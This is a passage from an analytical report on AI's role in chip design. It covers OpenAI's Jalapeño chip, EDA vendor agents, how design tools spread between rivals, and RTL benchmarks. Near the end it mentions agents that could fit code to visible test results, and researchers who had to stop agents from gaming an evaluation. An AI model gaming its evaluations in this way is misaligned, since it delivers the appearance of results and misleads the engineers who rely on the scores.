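OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's published power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying work per watt by those ratings gives the work per chip. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño peaks at about 13,700 tokens a second and the GB300 at about 16,500, or 20% more. On Kimi K2.5, the GB300's peak is 30% higher. Jalapeño's lead in peak work per watt on these two models therefore comes from using half the power, although a GB300 chip contains two large compute dies (pieces of silicon) and Jalapeño has one.

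Work per watt is probably the right measure for OpenAI. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) that data-centre power limits the company more than money or floor space does.

SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models still answered correctly, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests used single requests, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step sessions of AI agents. SemiAnalysis prefers a benchmark based on such sessions and has seen no Jalapeño results on it. The three models tested are not the newest open models.

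It also objects to the choice of rival. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and so does Nvidia's Rubin, which was starting to reach customers in August. Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 did in 2025, when the GB200's software was less mature, so that figure doesn't show that Rubin is far ahead of Jalapeño.

In SemiAnalysis's comparison of early results, Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin, at about the same cost per token. Only Rubin's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check together, so Jalapeño may have more room to improve. The software for both chips was immature, and the ranking could change.

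### What the models contributed

OpenAI's most specific claim about the silicon is that AI reduced the vector units' area by 8% and the matrix engine's by 10%. The matrix engine does most of a language model's arithmetic, and the vector units do many of the smaller operations around it. The AI-assisted blocks were also faster and used less power than the initial versions, but OpenAI did not give SemiAnalysis the exact conditions for the comparison.

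The saving across the whole chip is smaller. Suppose the matrix engine takes up 30% of the die and the vector units 10%, both invented shares. The saving is then

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.038

or 3.8% of the die, enough room for about 4% more circuitry. OpenAI did use the space to fit in more compute. Where electricity is the limit, though, extra circuits help only if they also do more work per watt.

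Engineers might have found the same savings themselves. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that the models had improved components that people had already optimised. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that human designers could have made all of the changes, which were already on the experts' lists but would have taken them "another month to get to". So the models saved about a month on this part of the work or, if the tape-out date was fixed, made the chip slightly better by that date.

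Models also helped with the slow cycle of testing and correcting the design. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that, according to Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents run the design tools, read the logs, look for the cause of a failure and adjust the settings for another attempt. They cover far more of the project than AlphaChip does, since verification can take most of the effort. OpenAI has not published how many engineering hours the agents saved.

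In the clearest comparison between AI and experts, AI-written kernels for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's experts. The parts were attention and the "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If those parts took half of the model's running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. Unlike the area savings, this gain came after the chip existed, and OpenAI can have AI write kernels for each new model.

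Within two months, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also helped engineers get the three public models running well, though none was in the original production plan. SemiAnalysis saw throughput more than double at some response speeds in under two weeks. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%, so engineers can test a kernel before running it on hardware, using the same kind of automatic check that AlphaEvolve needs.

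Having AI that can write code also affected the chip's architecture. Many AI chips let software control exactly when data moves into local memory. Jalapeño relies on the hardware to fetch data before the cores need it, which can be faster but is harder to program well. TechInsights reports that OpenAI uses Codex to find suitable fetching patterns for each size of calculation. TechInsights still considers the chip's software a weak point, while SemiAnalysis regards it as proven. The speed of the recent work supports SemiAnalysis's view, but running a few benchmark models is a much narrower test than handling OpenAI's daily traffic.

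### Memory, architecture and people

Much of Jalapeño's advantage has other causes. Its memory delivers 15.4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for each GB300 chip, based on Tom's Hardware's figure for a rack of 72. If memory speed were the only limit, that difference would make token generation about 1.9 times faster. The measured advantage in the shortest time per token was 2.7 to 4.1 times. The rest presumably comes from the architecture, the software and the number of chips sharing each request, and AI may have helped with some of that.

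The team was also experienced. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers, including some who had designed Google's TPUs. Ho had worked on several TPU generations and, before that, co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging that joins a large processor to its memory, partly through its work for Google.

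SemiAnalysis sees the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but it also credits heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team. No comparable team has built the same chip without AI, so nobody can say how much each factor mattered. Microsoft and Meta have worked on their own AI chips for longer but, in SemiAnalysis's view, with less success. This suggests that money alone doesn't explain the result, but it doesn't show how much was due to the engineers and how much to the models.

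### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of this kind. It attributes the speed to close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models. OpenAI also writes "from design to production in nine months" in the announcement, but volume production comes two years after tape-out.

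SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out in November 2025. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with Ho, Lorica (2026) mentions hearing nine, 16 and 19 months. The nine- and 16-month figures can both be correct because they start from different events. A nine-month count would start in February 2025, months after OpenAI first hired chip engineers. SemiAnalysis says design work also began in mid-2024, so the nine months may leave out early decisions about the architecture.

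Futurum Group says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is considered fast for a leading AI chip. Nine months would save 9 to 15 months, and 16 months would save 2 to 8. The 16-month count is the fairer comparison because Futurum's range also starts from the concept. Sixteen months is still very quick for a company that had no chip team at the start.

### From the first hire to full production

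The following timeline combines dates from OpenAI and SemiAnalysis. The start date of the nine-month design period is an estimate. The arrival date of the first silicon is also an estimate, based on SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI had worked with real chips for three months by late August.

| Period | Work | Months |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to February 2025 | Hiring and early design | 7 |
| February to November 2025 | Main design, ending in tape-out | 9 |
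| November 2025 to May 2026 | Manufacture of the first samples | 6 |
| May to December 2026 | Testing, corrections, software and first deployment | 7 |
| December 2026 to December 2027 | Gradual increase to high-volume production | 12 |

The whole path takes 41 months, and the main design takes nine of them, or 22%. If AI had completed that design instantly, the whole path would still have taken 32 months, a speedup of only 1.28 times. First deployment would have come after 20 months instead of 29.

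The time AI saved is smaller still. If it saved only the month that Brockman mentioned, it shortened the path from 42 months to 41, or by about 2%. If AI accounts for the entire difference between 24 months and 16, it shortened the path from 49 months to 41, or by 16%. The true figure is probably between these, since the agents' work on verification would have saved time beyond Brockman's month.

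AI can also shorten later stages, as it did when Codex wrote kernels for the new chip. Nvidia finished Rubin's tape-out a month before OpenAI finished Jalapeño's, yet OpenAI had more benchmark results to show by August. But even if hiring, design, testing and software took no time, making the samples and expanding production would still take 18 months. By the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, that caps the speedup at about 2.3 times unless factories and data-centre builders also become faster.

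### Deployment and the second generation

Broadcom reported in September that it had shipped Jalapeño chips, while SemiAnalysis wrote in late August that OpenAI had only engineering samples. Both can be true if the early shipments were samples. OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026. A revised version was being manufactured in August, and SemiAnalysis says this version does about 25% more work per watt than the chip it saw tested.

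Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor after that, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that a set of 128 chips and its host computers use roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would run about a million chips, before allowing for cooling.

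Design speed will not determine whether OpenAI reaches that number. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more AI chips, but that he worried customers might not be able to install them on time. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Tan attributed this risk to memory shortages and delays in building data centres.

The second-generation chip was approaching tape-out in September, ten months after the first reached it, and the third was in development. The second chip will be a better test of AI's contribution, because the models that worked on Jalapeño's silicon date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones are now available. But an experienced team with an existing design to build on should be faster anyway. The gap between tape-outs is also a poor measure of how long the second design took, because OpenAI works on several generations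 at once.

### Jalapeño and the chip loop

The first two links of the chip loop hold, since AI improved parts of the design and the resulting chips work. The third link, from hardware to usable compute, depends on deployment and will matter mostly from 2027. Some of that compute may go to companies other than OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*, Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips, although it could also use them to serve OpenAI's models.

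The fourth link is the least direct because Jalapeño runs trained models and does not train them. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, OpenAI still regards Nvidia as a key partner for training, though it is considering using its own chips for that too. Tom's Hardware notes that the low-precision number format behind Jalapeño's highest speeds may not be accurate enough for training. OpenAI also describes a "flywheel" in which better chips lead to better products and more revenue for the next chips, but the revenue is a source of funding, like a trading firm's profits.

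A chip used only for inference can still help design other chips, because it can run the agents that check and improve a design. Samples of Jalapeño already run a version of Codex in the laboratory. But hundreds of agents working overnight need very little of the compute that a million chips would provide, so OpenAI could run many more of them without Jalapeño. The second-generation design was also nearly finished before Jalapeño entered regular service, so the third generation is the first that Jalapeño could do much to improve.

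## Commercial chip-design tools and how fast a lead spreads

OpenAI's models helped design the Jalapeño chip, but its engineers still used the industry's standard software for the final checks before manufacture. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together earn more than 90% of the world's revenue from chip-design software, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a survey by the Chinese newsletter 海外独角兽 ("Overseas Unicorn"). When one of these vendors improves a tool, it can sell the improvement to OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD alike. How far any of these customers gets ahead then depends on the diffusion lag, the time between one company getting an improvement and its rivals getting it too.

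The vendors' main products turn RTL code into a layout and check that the result will work. They also license ready-made circuit blocks and sell machines that imitate a chip so that engineers can test software before the chip exists. Customers rarely switch vendors, because they have years of scripts and habits built around one set of tools, and a mistake with unfamiliar tools could mean a second tape-out.

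### How DSO.ai and Cerebrus search

Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020, and Cadence introduced Cerebrus in 2021. Both choose settings for the software that lays out a chip. The settings control things like how tightly the software packs cells and how hard it works to fix late signals. Engineers used to adjust them by trial and error, which these tools automate:

1. Engineers supply the design, their goals for power, speed and area, and the settings the tool may change.
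2. The tool starts many runs of the ordinary layout software, each with different settings.
3. It scores the resulting layouts against the goals.
4. It uses the scores to pick settings for the next runs, and repeats until the engineers are satisfied or the time runs out.

With 20 settings and five values for each, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations, which is far too many to try. If a run takes a day and a company can afford 30 at once, two weeks allow only 420 runs, so the tool has to learn quickly which settings matter. Synopsys (2025) says it uses reinforcement learning to optimise chips, as AlphaChip does. But AlphaChip places the macros itself, while DSO.ai changes how the existing placement algorithm runs. This difference may be why Synopsys can sell reinforcement learning successfully even though Thomas Andersen of Synopsys says the method hasn't worked inside core algorithms.

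The approach can only find layouts that the underlying software would produce under some combination of settings. More compute allows more runs, which adds a fourth link to the chip loop, but the link is weak because doubling the runs from 420 to 840 would probably improve the best layout only slightly.

Cadence says customers have used its optimisation and assistant tools, including Cerebrus, in more than 1,000 tape-outs. That is good evidence that engineers find them useful, but it doesn't show how much the tools improved the chips.

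### Agents that run the tools

The vendors' newer products are agents that use language models to operate the design software. Synopsys calls its agents AgentEngineer and the platform that coordinates them Autopilot. The agents cover verification, layout, analog circuits and manufacturing, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, a reprint of the company's September 2026 announcement.

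Cadence bought the start-up ChipStack in November 2025 and launched an agent under that name three months later. The agent writes RTL and tests, runs them, and tries to fix whatever fails. Cadence has since added ViraStack for analog design and InnoStack for layout and final checks. Siemens sells a toolkit that lets general coding agents such as Claude Code use its verification software. It has also added self-checking agents to its Fuse system, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*.

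Downing (2026) observes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the vendors mean different things by "autonomous" and that all the agents depend on older tools. That dependence is useful because a language model can propose a faulty circuit, and the older tools simulate it and catch many of the faults, much as AlphaEvolve's evaluator discards bad programs.

Few customers have published their own measurements. The figures below mix those with claims by the vendors.

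| Tool | Who reports the gain | Work measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence ChipStack | Tenstorrent, a customer | Formal verification of three blocks | Up to 4 times faster |
| Cadence ChipStack | Altera, a customer | Verification in some areas | About 10 times less effort |
| Cadence ChipStack | Cadence, about Nvidia | Checking RTL | Over 40 times faster |
| Synopsys front-end agents | Synopsys | Writing and verifying RTL | 2 times more productive |
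| Synopsys debugging agents | Synopsys, from early evaluations | Finding and fixing errors | 25–40% less time |
| Synopsys verification agent | Synopsys | Time to validated RTL | Up to 50 times faster |

Tenstorrent's figure is the most informative because the company says what it tested (three important blocks) and for how long (three months), but it is a best case and appears in Cadence's own press release. Cadence's claim about Nvidia is partly a forecast. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design* says each Nvidia engineer "will use" the agents, which would cut a typical five-week round of checks to less than a day.

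The highest number, a 50-fold speed-up, comes from Synopsys (2026), which announced it in July without naming the customer or the design. Synopsys repeated the figure in September alongside a "30% productivity boost", which may be closer to what a whole engineering team would notice. In Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Agentic AI Chip Design with AMD and Microsoft*, the company gives the lower range for debugging and says that AMD is still evaluating the agents.

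Faster verification speeds up a whole project by less, because the other work still takes as long as before. ChipAgents, a start-up that sells similar agents, says verification takes about 60% of engineering time. If all of that work became four times faster, total design effort would fall to 55% of what it was, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Making verification 50 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.4 times. If debugging makes up half of verification, a share assumed here for illustration, the 25–40% saving would cut total effort by 7.5% to 12%.

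Tenstorrent's trial is also a small example of the chip loop. The company designs AI chips, and it used its own hardware to run Cadence's agent, which helped check its next processor cores. But Tenstorrent could presumably have run the agent on other companies' chips, so its own hardware did little to speed up the work.

### Why vendors sell to everyone

A chipmaker that invents a better design tool can keep it secret and sell better chips, but a tool vendor makes money by selling the tool itself, and each additional customer adds revenue at little extra cost. A vendor that sold to only one chipmaker would give up the fees from all the others. Synopsys, one such vendor, had revenue of about $7 billion in its 2025 financial year.

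Direct rivals therefore use the same products. Nvidia and Qualcomm are both early users of ChipStack. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, used Synopsys software to design the packaging of its MI455X, according to Synopsys (2026). Synopsys says it also supplied tools for Arm's new data-centre processor.

DBTA's *NVIDIA and Synopsys Expand Partnership to Transform Design and Engineering* reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys shares. Even so, the partnership "is not exclusive", according to the companies' announcement, reprinted in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA and Synopsys Announce Strategic Partnership to Revolutionize Engineering and Design*.

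Licences for design software commonly run for about three years and include updates, so an existing customer can get a new feature as soon as the vendor releases it. A company using a competing vendor's tools might wait until its licence expires to switch, and by then its own vendor will probably have copied the feature.

### A 10% better chip

Suppose a company's design tool makes each new chip 10% better than it would otherwise be, and the company releases a chip every two years. Its rivals make the same ordinary progress but get each 10% improvement later. The table gives the company's lead if this delay, the diffusion lag, is six months or three years.

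| Months since the first better chip | Lead with a six-month lag | Lead with a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 10% | 10% |
| 6–24 | 0% | 10% |
| 24–30 | 10% | 21% |
| 30–36 | 0% | 21% |
| 36–48 | 0% | 10% |
| 48–54 | 10% | 21% |
| 54–60 | 0% | 21% |
| 60–72 | 0% | 10% |

With a six-month lag, the company is ahead for a quarter of the time, and its average lead is 2.5%. With a three-year lag, its second improvement arrives before rivals have the first, and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. From then on the lead alternates between 21% and 10%, averaging about 15%. On average, the company is ahead by

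lag / design cycle

improvements, which is 0.25 for the short lag and 1.5 for the long one.

Neither lead keeps growing, because rivals eventually receive every improvement. For a lead to grow, the extra compute has to make the company's next improvement larger than 10%. With the illustrative loop gain of 0.06 from earlier, a 10% gain adds 0.6 percentage points to the next one. If rivals get the better chip after six months, they have the same extra compute for three-quarters of the next design cycle, so only about 0.15 points of that benefit the company alone. With a three-year lag, all 0.6 points do. If the loop gain were 0.6 instead, the company's exclusive benefit would be about 1.5 points with the six-month lag and 6 points with the three-year lag, so secrecy would matter much more.

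Both leads are also small compared with the growth of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 10% gain equals 29 days of growth and a 21% gain equals 58 days. A rival could cancel out the larger lead by building its data centres two months sooner.

### How long the lag is now

The rollout of Synopsys' agents gives a rough idea of how long such tools take to spread. Synopsys (2025) demonstrated its first AgentEngineer prototype in September 2025. Synopsys (2026) says that by March 2026 customers were already using agents to write and verify RTL, which normally takes a team four to six months on a large chip. The company planned to make its Autopilot platform generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026), so a customer with early access could have been about nine months ahead of the rest.

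Buyers' trials add further delay. In a typical trial of a start-up's agents at a large chip company, according to 海外独角兽, fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand. A cautious rival that began such a trial only at general release would be 21 to 27 months behind. If the lag were exactly two years, the leader in the example would always be 10% ahead.

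Most rivals are probably quicker than that. They can join early trials, as Nvidia and Qualcomm did with ChipStack, and they may trust an established vendor sooner than a start-up. For tools that anyone can buy, the lag is probably between six months and two years. A rival's chips come later still, since it may be halfway through a design when it gets the tool.

### Private data and in-house tools

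Two companies with the same tool may get different results. Real chip designs, and the records of what went wrong with them, mostly stay inside the companies that made them. An agent that can consult a company's records of twenty years of mistakes should be more useful than the same agent at a new firm. Autopilot lets agents remember earlier work and reuse skills, so each customer's version could improve with use.

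Vendors could spread those lessons by training one model on every customer's designs, but customers would object to their designs helping competitors. OpenAI and Synopsys have promised not to train their joint model on customer data. This protects a large chipmaker's advantage, because its competitors can use the same general tool but can't draw on the chipmaker's experience.

In-house tools spread more slowly than commercial ones because their owners have no need to sell them. Google released AlphaChip's code but not the TPU blocks it used to train its best agents. OpenAI has not offered its Jalapeño design agents as a product. Both companies still rely on commercial software for the later stages of design, though, so they can keep only part of the process secret by using in-house tools. An agent developed outside the three vendors also needs their software, and the vendors could restrict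 access to it.

### OpenAI's agreement with Synopsys

OpenAI has chosen to offer its chip-design skill to other companies instead of keeping it for its own chips. In September 2026, it agreed with Synopsys to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that learns to operate Synopsys' tools as an expert engineer would. Synopsys (2026) describes the two companies as "preferred partners", a weaker term than "exclusive". They plan to sell the model to customers worldwide and share the revenue, according to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, and leading chipmakers are already trying the technology.

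Brockman said the aim was to take weeks or even months off the design process (林, 2026, *AI加速晶片開發*). OpenAI pays Synopsys a subscription to train the model on its tools. The model's designs must still pass Synopsys' conventional checks, so Synopsys keeps selling its older software along with the new model.

The agreement could still give OpenAI a head start. Its chip team may be able to use early versions, and its researchers will learn which kinds of training make a model good at chip design. They could apply that knowledge to later models without sharing it. Other AI developers have alternatives, though. Synopsys lets customers connect their own agents and outside models to Autopilot, and Cadence's agent works with several companies' models.

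### Start-ups with their own loops

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that designs whole chips. In January 2026, less than two months after its public launch, the company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised it. Nvidia's venture capital arm was among the investors. Ricursive had raised $335 million in total, and its founders describe repeated rounds of chip improvement as a path to artificial general intelligence, according to a news report reposted by Nenni (*AI chip startup Ricursive hits $4B valuation two months after launch*).

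In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini says that Ricursive's first customers would be existing chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek. Later, Ricursive wants to design custom chips for companies that have no chip engineers. Both plans would spread the gains widely, but Ricursive could still keep the model behind the service secret and use it to design better chips for its own training.

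Ricursive's choice of training data makes such secrecy easier. Goldie says the company will keep each customer's designs separate and rely on synthetic data, meaning artificial designs it generates itself. She expects this to yield far more examples than customers could provide. It is uncertain whether models will learn the same things from artificial designs as from real ones. Scoring the designs is also slow, because a circuit that looks better after synthesis may turn out worse after placement and routing, and finding out can take days.

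Architect Labs, another start-up, says that its AI designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication 半导体行业观察, also reports the company's claim that AI models running on Redwood found improvements to Redwood itself, which would be a very short feedback loop. So far the design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and not on a chip of its own.

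Architect Labs projects that a manufactured Redwood would process 1.75 times as much as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano on about 53% of the power. The Orin Nano is a small computer for robots and similar devices, so this comparison is weak evidence about data-centre chips. The two-week design time is more relevant to AI training, if it holds for larger designs.

A start-up that kept its loop private would have to make its own chips and compete with the companies whose data could help it. 海外独角兽 expects such start-ups to have more trouble finding partners and data than those that sell agents. ChipAgents, which sells agents, says more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its product.

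### Export controls and Chinese tools

Governments can lengthen the lag for a whole country. In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told the three large vendors that they needed licences to sell design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare-earth exports. A 2022 US rule had already restricted exports of software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the most advanced chips.

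The 2025 restrictions lasted less than six weeks, a small part of a two-year design cycle, so they probably delayed few chips. A lasting ban would leave Chinese chipmakers dependent on older copies and domestic tools, and the lag could then approach or exceed the three years in the example. It would not slow the spread of tools among American companies, so Nvidia would gain an advantage over Huawei but not over AMD.

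Hosted models would make such a ban easier to enforce. A customer may be able to keep running software already installed on its own computers, but GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI could cut off access immediately.

A ban also gives Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy from domestic vendors, whose tools then improve with use. Empyrean Technology, a leading Chinese vendor, says its agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). Saving three weeks would shorten a two-year project by about 3%, and only if the rest of the project had been waiting for that task. The claim came a year after Synopsys showed its first prototype. Empyrean's agents may be much worse than Synopsys', but the idea of having a language model run design software reached China without anyone selling it there.

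## General language models against specialist chip-design tools

AlphaChip can only lay out chips. The Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve's circuit change and the OpenAI models that wrote kernels for Jalapeño can also write essays and solve mathematics problems. The capability that compounds will stay narrow if specialists like AlphaChip turn out to be the best chip designers, but if general models do, the company with the best chip designer will also have a system that is strong in many other fields.

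### ChipNeMo against GPT-4

In 2023 a specialist model had an advantage over general ones. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nvidia further trained Llama 2, Meta's general language model, on about 24 billion tokens of text, including private chip code and documents. For the largest version this took 20,500 hours of graphics-processor time, about 1.2% of what Meta had used for the original training.

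Nvidia then compared ChipNeMo with GPT-4, the leading general model of the time. Human graders preferred ChipNeMo's answers to 88 questions about Nvidia's designs and test systems. ChipNeMo also wrote better scripts for two chip-design tools. GPT-4 got almost none of the simpler scripts right for one of them, an in-house tool with private commands. GPT-4 did better at summarising bug reports, which takes less specialist knowledge.

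Much of ChipNeMo's lead came from information that was not in GPT-4's training data. When Nvidia let both models look up passages in its documents, GPT-4's score rose by 1.68 points on a seven-point scale and ChipNeMo's by 0.56, which narrowed the gap by about 1.1 points without any retraining. Nvidia does not seem to have published a comparison with newer general models, but tests of RTL writing show how the balance between general and specialist models has shifted since.

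### Tests of writing RTL

In VerilogEval and RTLLM, the two most widely used tests, a model reads a description of a small circuit and writes the Verilog code for it. The code passes if it produces the correct outputs for test inputs in a simulator. VerilogEval's problems average only 16 lines of code, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), and the best systems now solve more than 95% of them.

Nvidia therefore built a harder test, CVDP, introduced in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025). About 35 hardware engineers wrote its problems, and 783 passed quality checks. They fall into 13 categories, such as extending an existing module, fixing a bug or writing tests for someone else's circuit. The usual score is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, averaged over five tries. In mid-2025 the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34%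 of the code-writing problems.

Two Nvidia teams have since tried different approaches. *ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) paired a specialist with a general model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The specialist was an open coding model trained further on 1.7 million examples of writing, editing and debugging RTL. It wrote the code, a simulator ran the benchmark's tests, and Claude generated instructions for the specialist to fix any errors. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used no specialist. Its agent ran GPT-5.3, a general model, in a loop that edited the code, ran the tests and kept any version that passed.

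The table gives the percentage of CVDP problems solved. The first four systems had one attempt at a time, while the last two could try again after seeing test results.

| System | Completing code | Writing from a specification | Modifying code | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRTL, an earlier specialist | 25 | 29 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 42 | 44 | 54 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38 | 49 | 43 | 51 |
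| Nvidia's new specialist | 40 | 50 | 65 | 56 |
| New specialist with Claude 4 Sonnet | 81 | 96 | 91 | 91 |
| GPT-5.3 agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

ScaleRTL had led the field on the older tests but did worse here than both general models. The new specialist beat them in every category, though by a wide margin only at modifying code. When Deng and colleagues replaced the specialist with Claude in their paired system, the system still did well, but slightly worse than before.

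The GPT-5.3 agent also reached 100% on five more CVDP categories, on VerilogEval and on RTLLM. It used a newer model than Deng and colleagues' system and had more chances. It needed 82 rounds to finish the code-completion problems, while Deng and colleagues stopped at 30. So a specialist tool might still make GPT-5.3 faster or cheaper, even though it solved all of these problems without one.

A perfect score on these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent saw the results of the same tests that decided its score and could have fitted its code to them, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The tests can also miss bugs. *GateTruth* (2026) reports that when bugs were planted in 46 benchmark designs, the tests for the median design caught only 74% of them. The same check was impossible on CVDP because Nvidia withholds the correct solutions to stop models from learning them.

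Specialist models still do well for their size. *RTL-Interact* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that solves 48.7% of CVDP problems in one attempt, two percentage points more than DeepSeek-V3.2, the much larger general model that supplied its training examples. A small model is cheaper to run, and a chipmaker can keep it on its own computers instead of sending secret designs to an AI company.

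### Verification is still the weak point

General models have been worse at testing circuits than at writing them. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 53% of the faulty designs in CVDP but solved only 6% of the problems that required writing a checker, the part of a test program that checks whether a circuit's output is right. The GPT-5.3 agent solved 4% of the checker problems in its first round and all of them by round 19, again with access to the test results.

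A newer benchmark hides those results. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DVBench*, give an agent a circuit's specification and a list of its inputs and outputs, but not its code. The agent has to build a complete test environment, which succeeds only if it meets all these conditions:

- It compiles and accepts the correct design.
- It catches all ten bugs that experts have planted in copies of the design.
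- Its tests exercise at least 90% of the design on each of four measures.
- Its model of the circuit predicts every output exactly.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of 95 designs, or 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 17%. GPT-6 Astra's test environments compiled for all 95 designs, accepted the correct version of 90 and caught 86% of the planted bugs on average. But they caught all ten bugs in only 53 designs and exercised enough of the circuit in only 35.

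Qian and colleagues examined 50 failures and attributed 35 of them to insufficient testing. One circuit had to accept network packets with a particular type code. The agent tried various wrong codes but never one that differed from the right code only in its last bit, so it missed a bug that made the circuit ignore that bit.

The 21% probably understates what these agents could do in a real project. Engineers normally use coverage reports to find the parts of a design their tests have missed and then add tests for them, but DVBench gave the agents no such reports. The best agent also spent an average of only 16 minutes on each attempt. Even so, verification takes up so much of a project that the agents' weakness at it limits time savings more than their remaining errors in writing RTL do.

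### Agents that carry out whole designs

Verkor's agent laid out a small processor in twelve hours, which shows how quickly progress can carry over into chip design. But Krishna and colleagues found that the models they used in December 2025 sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, like ordinary software. In one case, the agent inferred that fewer dependent lines of code would make a circuit faster. It also needed a very precise specification. Without a stated limit on clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor.

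Five months later, Verkor had redesigned the agent and switched to general models released in April 2026. According to *Design Conductor 2.0*, the new version can handle tasks 80 times larger and write its own specification from a rough idea. The AI accelerator it designed has 5,129 arithmetic units. Verkor changed the models and the agent together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *From Seed to BLOOM*, started from a design that people had already worked on for more than a decade, the open-source processor core BOOM from the University of California, Berkeley. Their agents run Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, chosen at random, and improve the core in repeated rounds:

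1. Several agents each study one part of the core, such as a cache, and propose one improvement.
2. Another agent finds the slowest signal paths and shortens them.
3. Further agents write the improvements in RTL and fix whatever fails in simulation.
4. A simulator measures the new core's speed on samples of standard programs, while a commercial synthesis tool estimates its clock rate and area.
5. Every few rounds, an agent combines good changes from different versions.

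In less than a month, the agents raised the work done per clock cycle by 85% and the clock rate by 27%. Together, these gains made the core 2.34 times as fast on the full set of standard programs. The core also takes up 33% more area, so its speed per unit of area rose by about 76%.

A commercial core would probably leave less room for improvement, since companies can afford far larger design teams than Berkeley's. The clock rate is an estimate from before layout. It assumes an old 130-nanometre process because confidentiality agreements kept the team from showing agents the details of newer ones. The team also spent many months developing the loop, including ways to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. The core is a general-purpose processor, so the result is weak evidence of how far agents could improve an AI chip that Nvidia or Google has already optimised.

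### Who does what

These agents all depend on conventional chip-design software. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a list of logic gates into a finished layout. One agent breaks the job into steps, and another sends commands to Innovus, Cadence's layout program, which places the cells, routes the wires and calculates the timing. Other agents extract the important numbers from Innovus's long logs, look for the cause of any failure and choose settings for the next attempt.

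This division of work suits both kinds of system. The largest circuit in Li and colleagues' benchmark has about 1.5 million cells, and a conventional solver can adjust all their positions together. A language model is badly suited to that because it writes one token at a time. But the solver can't read a specification, or work out from a log that a poor floor plan caused a routing problem. The vendors' agents divide the work in much the same way.

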